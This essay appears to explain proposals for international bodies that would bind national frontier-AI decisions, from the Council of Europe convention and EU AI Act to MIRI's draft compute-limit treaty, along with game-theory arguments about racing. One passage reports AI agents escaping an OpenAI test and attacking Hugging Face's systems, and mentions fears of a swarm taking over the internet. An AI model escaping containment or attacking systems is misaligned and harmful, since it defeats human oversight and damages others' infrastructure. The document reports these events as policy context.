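# Should international bodies bind national decisions on frontier AI? The proposals and the democratic objection

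## What does it mean for an international body to bind a country's frontier AI policy?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike software built for one job, a general-purpose model can write computer code, answer medical questions and operate other programs on its own as an "agent". A system at the frontier one year has usually fallen behind it the next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of these systems. Some governments, researchers and company leaders want an international body to limit how countries develop frontier AI. An international body is an organisation that states set up with its own organs and decision rules. Opponents reply that such a body would take decisions away from voters and their elected governments.

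Four decisions are at stake. The first is whether to train a new system, which means running a long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data. The second is how to test it, for instance for the ability to help build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The third is when to release it, and to whom. The fourth is whether to pause, which can mean halting a training run or withdrawing a system that people already use.

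Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, that a small number of private firms now decide what AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, but he describes their international responses so far as "overwhelmingly non-binding". An international body would therefore usually limit frontier AI indirectly, by obliging governments to impose the limits on companies.

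### Declarations, treaties and delegated powers

A declaration records what governments believe or intend but creates no legal duty. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to work together on it. They could later change course without breaking any law. Two years later, Chesterman recounts, Britain and the United States had renamed the safety institutes they had set up around that summit, and the 2025 meeting, which many attendees thought was closer to a trade show, had replaced "AI Safety" in its name with "AI Action".

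A treaty obligation is a duty that a state accepts, normally by signing the treaty and then ratifying it, which often requires a vote in parliament. The duty is binding, meaning that the state may not lawfully ignore it while it remains a party to the treaty, even if no one can enforce it. One example for AI is a duty to report to the other parties, within two years of joining, on what the government has done to control the risks of AI. The legislature that approves such a duty can read it first, but the duty still applies under later legislatures, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not let a state use its domestic law as an excuse for a breach.

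Delegation goes further by giving an international body the power to make later decisions that members have not each approved. For example, the EU's member states have given the European Commission, the Union's executive, the power to evaluate an AI model and restrict its sale in Europe, and no national parliament votes on that model. Most of the democratic worry is about delegation because a legislature that delegates approves a procedure without knowing what decisions it will produce. One treaty can both set a fixed duty and delegate. It might require tests of every system above a capability threshold (a measured level of AI ability that triggers a duty) and also let a council of experts move the threshold.

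### Bound in law, compelled in fact

A state can owe a legal duty that nobody can enforce. If a treaty has no court, inspectors or penalties, a government that breaks it may face nothing worse than complaints from the other parties and an awkward debate at home. The breach is still unlawful, and that is enough to change what some governments do.

Conversely, a country outside every AI treaty is legally free to set its own policy but may still have little choice about it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump warned the EU it would pay "a very big price" after Brussels announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a separate EU law on digital markets. Such a threat creates no legal obligation, and any effect it has comes from economic weight.

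### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to a world treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's (2024) Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed, but China has not.

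Signatures alone do not bring the convention into force, however. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe's November list, whose last entry is dated 9 November, contains no other ratifications. The convention therefore had two of the five and was not in force. Only Bosnia's counts towards the three, since the EU is not a member. Three more ratifications in December 2026, two of them by member states, would bring the convention into force on 1 April 2027.

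Even then it would touch frontier AI lightly, as the four decisions show:

- **Training.** The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Testing.** Each party must have measures that require testing before first use, but only "where appropriate".
- **Release.** No article obliges a government to license a release or to block one.
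- **Pausing.** Each party must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty is to consider the question. The answer stays national.

The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on an international law blog, criticises this as a "blanket exemption". That is a little too strong, because exempt activities are still supposed to respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. But the convention gives no outside body the power to rule on whether they do, and a government that sees frontier AI as a strategic asset could classify much of its AI activity as national security.

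The convention is also weak on private companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For other firms, each government declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. Norway chose the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it will apply the principles through its AI Act.

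This looseness was partly deliberate. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that negotiators had weakened the protections over time, notably by regulating private actors only indirectly. The drafting group met in confidence, so the public record does not show which governments asked for what. A 2020 feasibility study had set out the advantages of a "framework" convention, which states broad principles and leaves each country wide discretion: detailed duties might be premature, states would join more readily, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Stoyanova argues that abstract duties need not be weak, since human rights law can give them content. That is a fair point about a welfare office that uses biased software, but it helps much less with a decision to train a frontier system, because most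 of the training happens before the convention applies.

A government that ratified the treaty would accept real legal duties but delegate almost no later decisions. The Conference of the Parties, where member governments meet, can make recommendations. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and any party can leave on roughly three months' notice.

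### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much more binding. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to enact it, and it takes precedence over national law where the two conflict.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Every provider must keep certain technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among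 these risks. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrective steps, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

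The Office started using these powers within the month. Its first information requests, in August 2026, asked some developers about the security of their models and about independent evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) reports these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, along with an open letter from civil society groups who want the Commission to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary. The groups also point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs a capacity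 for verification, which means checking that a state or company is keeping an agreed limit.

For a member state, frontier AI is no longer a purely national subject. National authorities enforce the Act's rules for many other AI systems, but the AI Office oversees the providers of general-purpose models. If French voters elected a parliament that wanted looser rules for those models, that parliament could not repeal the Act. France would have to persuade the other governments and the European Parliament to amend it, or leave the Union. A single government cannot veto laws of this kind, because they pass the Council, where national ministers vote, with the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has already postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated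 products.

The Act is strong evidence that elected governments will accept a supranational authority over frontier AI. It is weaker evidence about what a global body could do, because the EU already had a directly elected parliament, a court that member states obey most of the time, and decades of shared law. The Act also applies to foreign companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American, owe these duties because they offer their models in Europe. The Act places no obligation on the United States itself, and Americans have no vote in the institutions that wrote it.

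### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Nothing the United Nations has set up on frontier AI binds anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments and other interested groups. The panel's mandate is to summarise evidence on the risks and opportunities of AI without prescribing policy. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can write rules, inspect companies or order a pause, and a state that ignores both breaches no obligation. The panel might matter later, because a treaty with capability thresholds would need a trusted source on what AI systems can do.

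The modest design reflects what governments would accept. Chesterman, principal researcher for the UN advisory body that reported on AI in 2024, writes that when the UN took up the matter that year there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. Participation was also uneven. The UN estimated that only the seven wealthy democracies of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that about a hundred countries had joined none.

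### Three majorities

Anyone who wants a stronger body than these has to answer a democratic objection. If an international body can overrule a government on AI policy, voters who dislike the policy can no longer be sure of changing it by replacing their government, and they cannot remove the international body. This is a form of the countermajoritarian objection, which holds that an institution is illegitimate, or at least needs special justification, if it can override an elected majority that cannot remove it.

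"Majority" can mean three things here. A national majority is most voters in one country. A majority of states is most governments in a body, and where each has one vote, Tuvalu's counts as much as India's. A majority of people is most of the people affected worldwide, and no institution currently counts them. These majorities can disagree. If a majority of states voted to halt a training run in California, the vote might override the national majority in the United States but match what a majority of people wanted. It might also override both, if the governments in favour represented few people or had never asked them.

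## What bodies have been proposed, and what could each require of a government?

The weakest proposal is a statement asking governments to consider creating an institution, and the strongest is a draft treaty that would ban all frontier training. This section orders the proposals by how much decision-making power they would take from national governments.

Most of the proposals rely on a threshold, and the kind of threshold determines when it can be applied. Evaluators can apply a capability threshold only once there is a system to test. A compute threshold depends on how many arithmetic operations the training takes, which engineers can estimate before they start. A rule meant to stop a training run in advance therefore almost has to use a compute threshold.

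### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It contains three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

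The statement's wording commits governments to little. Agreeing to explore an institution does not oblige a government to create one. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing a method for national agencies to use. When a system crosses a threshold, states would meet. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing, although only a law can make testing mandatory and the leaders do not promise to pass one. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that it does not ask outright for a slowdown.

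Some of the coverage makes stronger claims than the text supports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, describes a possible body to "supervise" frontier models. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes an endorsement of "the creation of an international AI agency".

Reports also differ on who signed. The official announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are two more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Straits Times lists the same 20 countries and the EU, while Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United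 States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

More leaders joined later, bringing the number of endorsements to more than 30 by 30 October, according to PYMNTS. Two days earlier, leaders from 31 countries had taken part in an online follow-up meeting, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Attending did not necessarily mean that a country had signed. Romania's foreign minister took part, for example, although Romania was not on the September list. Experts from interested countries will now discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

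France followed with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries signed (France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands), as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go badly wrong. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

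Neither statement has or needs an exit clause. If governments create an institution, its powers will depend largely on the legal route they use. The UN General Assembly can set up an advisory body by resolution, as it did with the scientific panel on AI, but it cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors. That would take a treaty or a Security Council order.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

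China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the Chinese government suggested basing it in that city. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The organization's stated purpose was to spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries, and to help governments coordinate their rules.

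The organisation, as Beijing announced it, had no voting rule, inspections, penalties or exit clause. A member could expect help with training and technology and would give up very little. The proposal ranks slightly above the Call only because it would create a standing organisation. Such bodies sometimes take on tasks their founders did not plan, and a host country usually has some influence over the agenda. But nothing in the 2025 proposal would let the organisation order a government to stop a training run.

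### A standards body that certifies countries

Robert Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope at present that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes an organisation that would set safety standards and certify the countries whose laws meet them. Governments could build it within months, and it would not send inspectors into companies. He cites the bodies that set rules for aviation and shipping, but his main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

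FATF has unusual power for an organisation that isn't based on a treaty. The leaders of the G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 Recommendations, which cover what a country's laws and regulators should do. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) explains that officials from other countries assess each jurisdiction in a "mutual evaluation". FATF can put a country with serious gaps on a "grey list" and monitor it more closely, and it puts the worst cases on a "black list". The US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) reports that at the June 2026 meeting FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list, removed Namibia and Algeria, and kept Iran on the black list.

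Private banks do most of the enforcement. FATF expects its members to make banks look harder at transactions involving a blacklisted country. A bank that mishandles a risky client could face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. Trager writes that many banks therefore stop doing business in blacklisted countries, which largely cuts those countries off from the world's financial system. For countries on the grey list, borrowing becomes more expensive and investment falls.

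FATF has about 40 members. Around 160 other jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards without having a full seat, although many take part through regional groups. The parliament of one of these countries can legally reject a Recommendation, but the country's banks may then lose their foreign partners, and that pressure can force it to comply.

For AI, Trager suggests standards that could include:

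- a ban on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure;
- a duty on governments to make companies accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties;
- strict oversight of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI with minimal human involvement, and a guarantee that people can stop it.

The members would revise the standards quickly after new incidents, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

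The first check on a country would be simple because laws are public. The body's staff could read American statutes and executive orders to find out whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. Since this wouldn't show whether companies obey the law, Trager would also use information from leading developers and from compute providers, the companies that rent out chips and servers. According to a summary of the essay by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the providers would watch for violations on their own systems and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. A global register of computing power might follow.

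A country that did not meet the standards would face trade restrictions. Members could refuse to import its AI products and could stop selling it what frontier AI needs: lithography machines from the Netherlands, optical equipment from Germany, memory from South Korea, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. Countries that met the standards would get easier access to advanced models and computing power.

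A core group would make decisions by consensus. The United States and China, which together hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, would have permanent seats but would still have to follow the rules. Any government in the core group could block a standard it disliked, even if a majority of states supported it. It is unclear from Actualno's summary whether a permanent member could also block a finding against itself. A country outside the core would have no veto and would face standards that other governments had written and could revise, with its trade at stake.

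Since a summit declaration would create the body, there would be no treaty to withdraw from. A government could presumably leave by announcing its withdrawal, but it would then lose its certificate, which is valuable because of the trade restrictions.

The idea is older than the *Foreign Affairs* essay. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries.

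Trager expects the United States and China to join eventually, because their companies would want to keep access to foreign markets and supplies. That is plausible for companies that sell in Europe, India and Japan, but only if the other members stay united when Washington threatens them with tariffs. Trager accepts that without chip tracking and on-site inspections the scheme could not stop a secret government programme. A poor country could also fail to meet an AI standard because it lacks trained evaluators. RUSI makes a similar point about FATF's new campaign against fraud, which it argues will succeed only if the countries where fraud originates have the means to act.

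Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a looser version that would need no certifying body. In a commentary that PYMNTS summarises, they suggest that India, Japan, Brazil, EU members and other middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. This would put direct pressure on companies and leave each government free to decide whether to take part.

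### An agency on the nuclear model

Støre compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). People who want "an IAEA for AI" usually want both an inspection agency and a treaty, like the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that defines what the agency inspects for.

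Countries without nuclear weapons promise in the NPT not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Each declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. If they find a problem, the agency's board of 35 governments can vote by majority to declare the country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but this requires nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A country can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

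Governments delegate real power to the IAEA. A majority of the states on its board can rule against a government that disagrees, and its inspectors can enter places where that government might not want them. But governments also keep much of their discretion. The IAEA checks that nuclear fuel does not end up in a bomb, but it does not decide whether a country may build a power station.

Some proposals use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model but would give an AI agency broader powers. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for efforts above a certain level of capability or computing power. Their agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. It would leave other matters, including what an AI may say,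 to individual countries. The proposal has no voting rule, penalty for governments or exit clause, so it is hard to tell whether a national parliament could resist the agency's decisions.

An AI agency could be much weaker or much stronger than this, depending on its treaty. If the treaty only required governments to declare large training runs, inspectors would check the declarations and a country could still train what it liked, but if it set a ceiling on training, inspectors would enforce a ban on anything above it. Under the nuclear model, the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept the inspections that everyone else does. A similar exemption for today's AI leaders would leave out the two countries where most frontier training takes place.

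### A treaty to ban superintelligence

In a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an international ban on developing superintelligence. He uses the term to mean AI that is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Under his proposal, the United States would ban its development at home first and then seek an agreement with other countries.

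Each member would have to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its territory. If someone outside the group tried, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti thinks they could detect an attempt because frontier AI depends on a few suppliers and very large buildings. One company in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

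A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing. Miotti would ban systems that could overpower a government, but no one can measure whether a system could do so until it is already very dangerous. An enforceable ban would need a limit that inspectors can check, and the essay does not define one. The ban would impose a severe duty on members, but it is unclear who would have the final say on what that duty meant. The essay names no body to decide whether a member has broken the ban, no voting rule and no exit clause.

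### A draft treaty with compute limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has long warned about superintelligence, has tried to supply those details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

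The draft prohibits any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and carry them out under monitoring. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the upper limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. People could keep using today's systems, but no company could lawfully train a new one at the frontier. Parties would also have to stop research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, so the duties would apply to university departments as well as data centres.

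To keep anyone from training in secret, the draft requires every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Some rough arithmetic shows why the number is so small. An H100 in practice performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when it trains a model, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. To reach 10²⁴ operations they would need:

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

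A hidden cluster below the limit is therefore too slow to break the ban in a practical amount of time. But it could pass the reporting threshold of 10²² in about 18 days, so that threshold would be much easier to evade.

A Coalition Technical Body, answerable to a council of member governments, would track the chips and verify how their owners use them. It could also change the compute thresholds, since a fixed limit would become too lenient as better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. But a country whose parliament ratified a limit of 10²⁴ operations could later be bound by a lower one.

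The treaty's penalties are the harshest in any of these proposals. If any country, including a non-member, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could take "protective actions", up to destroying AI hardware by force. A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to help the Technical Body ensure that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving.

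The table compares the six main proposals.

| Proposal | Who decides | What a member must do | How others check | After a breach | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Each government | Nothing binding | No system yet | Nothing | Stops supporting it |
| China's organisation, as proposed in 2025 | Not specified | Cooperate; no stated limits on AI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
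| Trager's standards body | Core group, by consensus | Put the standards into national law | Review of laws; reports from compute providers and developers | Loss of certificate; trade restrictions | No treaty to leave; certificate presumably lapses |
| Agency with the IAEA's and NPT's rules | Board of governments, by majority; then the Security Council | Declare activity, admit inspectors, respect treaty limits | Inspections | Sanctions, unless vetoed | Three months' notice |
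| Miotti's ban | Not specified | Prevent superintelligence at home | Tracking of chips and data centres | Sanctions and export controls on outsiders; nothing stated for members | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft | Technical body under a council of governments | Ban training above 10²⁴ operations; stop some research | Chip tracking and monitored facilities | Protective actions, including force | Twelve months' notice, with lasting limits |

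### What each could do about one training run

Suppose that a company in Canada plans a training run of 10²⁷ operations, which would take nearly ten months on 100,000 H100 chips. The government has examined and approved the plan, parliament has voted for it, and polls show that most voters agree. Canada belongs to every body described above, and the run exceeds whatever threshold each one uses.

The Call for Control, which Canada's prime minister signed in September, would have no legal effect. If UN members had created the institution it mentions, that institution could convene a meeting once the new system crossed a capability threshold. By then the company would have done much or all of the training. Other governments could ask Canada to delay the release, and Canada could refuse. China's organisation, as Beijing first described it, could not convene such a meeting, because it had no thresholds.

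Trager's body would examine Canadian law before the run itself. If the standards allowed large runs under outside evaluation, and Canada required such evaluation, the company could go ahead and Canada would keep its certificate. If the standards prohibited the run, the Canadian parliament would have to choose between changing the law and losing the certificate, but no one could order it to do either. A company that rented its chips would find it hard to hide the run, since the provider would report it. A company that owned its data centre might avoid that reporting unless the standards also covered owners.

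The trade restrictions would also come late. An embargo would cover only new chips, so the company could probably finish this model on the ones it already has. It would have trouble building the next model, though, and Canadian firms might be unable to sell this one abroad. Canada imports nearly all of its advanced chips, so these restrictions could be enough to change the vote in parliament.

The power of an agency like the IAEA over Canada's training run would depend on the treaty. If Canada only had to declare the run, inspectors would only verify the declaration. If the treaty prohibited runs of this size, a majority of governments on the agency's board could find Canada in breach and refer the case to the Security Council. The Council could then require every UN member to impose economic sanctions on Canada, unless the United States, Britain or France vetoed them. If the treaty had an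 exit clause like the NPT's, Canada could also withdraw on three months' notice by claiming that its supreme interests required it, and then lawfully start the run.

Miotti's ban might not apply. Canada could say that its system would be powerful but not superintelligent, and in his essay Miotti names nobody with the authority to contradict it. The other members would each have to judge whether the ban applied, and they could disagree. Only a large country could enforce its judgment, by cutting off Canada's supply of chips.

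MIRI's draft would make the run illegal despite the approval of parliament and the voters, because it is a thousand times over the limit. The Technical Body would probably know about the plan early, since the 100,000 chips would have to be in a facility it monitored. Canada's government would have to forbid the run. If it refused, other members could act against the data centre, by force as a last resort. If Canada withdrew instead, it would first have to spend a year helping to ensure that it could not carry out the run after leaving.

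## Why should a country be bound rather than decide for itself?

In the Canadian example, parliament and most voters had approved the training run. Anyone who wants an outside body to be able to stop it has to explain why Canada's own decision isn't enough. Advocates offer two arguments. The first is about coordination. Governments might all prefer to slow down but race anyway because none trusts the others. The second is that a system could harm people who have no vote in the country that builds it. The arguments are independent and support different kinds of agreement.

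### A two-country game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to pace or race. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean slowing down without stopping. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Racing means improving AI as fast as possible. The table gives illustrative values for each outcome, first to country A and then to country B.

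| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries race, they get powerful AI sooner but with a higher risk of disaster, so each gets a payoff of 2. If both pace, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Neither government wants to race if it is sure that the other will pace, because 4 is more than 3. But neither wants to pace alone. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will pace. A expects 4p from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so pacing is worthwhile when:

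4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p ≥ 2/3.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Credible information may be enough to solve it. If A can see that B is pacing, A will want to pace too, so no threats are needed. A promise alone is much weaker evidence. B is better off when A paces, whatever B does, so B would promise to pace even if it planned to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about a game with the same structure. The evidence has to be hard for B to fake, such as the results of an inspection.

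The lone racer's payoff might be 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects a lasting military lead. If B paces, A then gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both paced. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, information alone doesn't help, because A would race even if it knew that B was pacing.

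A penalty for racing can help. If it reduces a racing country's payoff by F, a country that races alone gets 5 − F. Once F is above 1, mutual pacing is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it. Mutual racing is also stable while F is below 2, so each country still needs some confidence that the other will pace. It should pace if p, the probability that the other does, is at least 2 − F, which is one half for a penalty of 1.5. Once F is above 2, pacing is best whatever the other country does.

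Deterrence depends on the penalty a cheater expects. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the actual penalty must be above 2 to make mutual pacing stable and above 4 to make pacing the best choice in every case.

This is a good argument for binding because it doesn't require anyone to override what voters want. National majorities in both countries could prefer mutual pacing and still not get it, since neither electorate controls the other government. Each would accept a limit on its own country in exchange for a limit on the other. But a legal duty changes a government's incentives only if the government loses something by breaching it, such as trade, reputation or the other side's restraint.

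### Which game are the United States and China in?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it within a day or so, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The total later reached 1,386. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

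Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. But the pressure the signatories describe exists in both games, because a country that paces alone gets 0 in either. The games differ in whether a government would race even if it knew the other was pacing, and the statement doesn't address that. The signatories also disagree among themselves, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some prefer voluntary mechanisms.

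Amodei, who signed the statement, published his own essay on 12 September. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up the development of its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, so a company will sometimes slow down alone after a serious enough incident.

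Amodei proposes three steps: evaluators who work inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. *The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, sets out his possible agreements for the last step, from easiest to hardest to reach. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing every powerful model before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. Even so, he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little.

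If he is right, the two countries are in several games at once. A ban on letting chatbots help people make biological weapons looks like the assurance game, because neither country would gain much by secretly breaking it. But a country that secretly broke a limit on recursive self-improvement might pull far ahead, so that limit looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. Information might be enough to sustain a shallow agreement, while a deep one would need penalties.

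The two governments have agreed to very little so far. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But neither side accepted a limit on AI, and Washington won't learn from incident reports how fast a laboratory in Hangzhou is training its next model.

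Trump's remarks around the summit are more revealing. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Later that month he said the contest would probably have no second place, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports. Xi instead talked about keeping AI under human control. But Trump claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

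These remarks suggest a possibility that neither version of the game covers. A government that expects to win the race, and doesn't think the risks are very high, may value mutual racing at more than 4. Such a government has no coordination problem and no reason to sign a treaty that penalises racing. Public remarks before a negotiation are poor evidence of what a leader would accept, and an incident worse than July's could change his mind. But for now, the coordination argument is much more persuasive to governments that already want to slow down than to the US government.

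The payoffs also differ between the two countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. More computing power means more experiments and more AI researchers running in parallel, so Parrack thinks the United States could pace without losing its advantage. This raises the US payoff for pacing while China races. If that payoff rose from 0 to 1 in the assurance version, pacing would become the better choice for the United States at a one-half probability that China would pace, instead of two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma version, racing would still be the better choice whatever China did.

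### Promises that nobody can check

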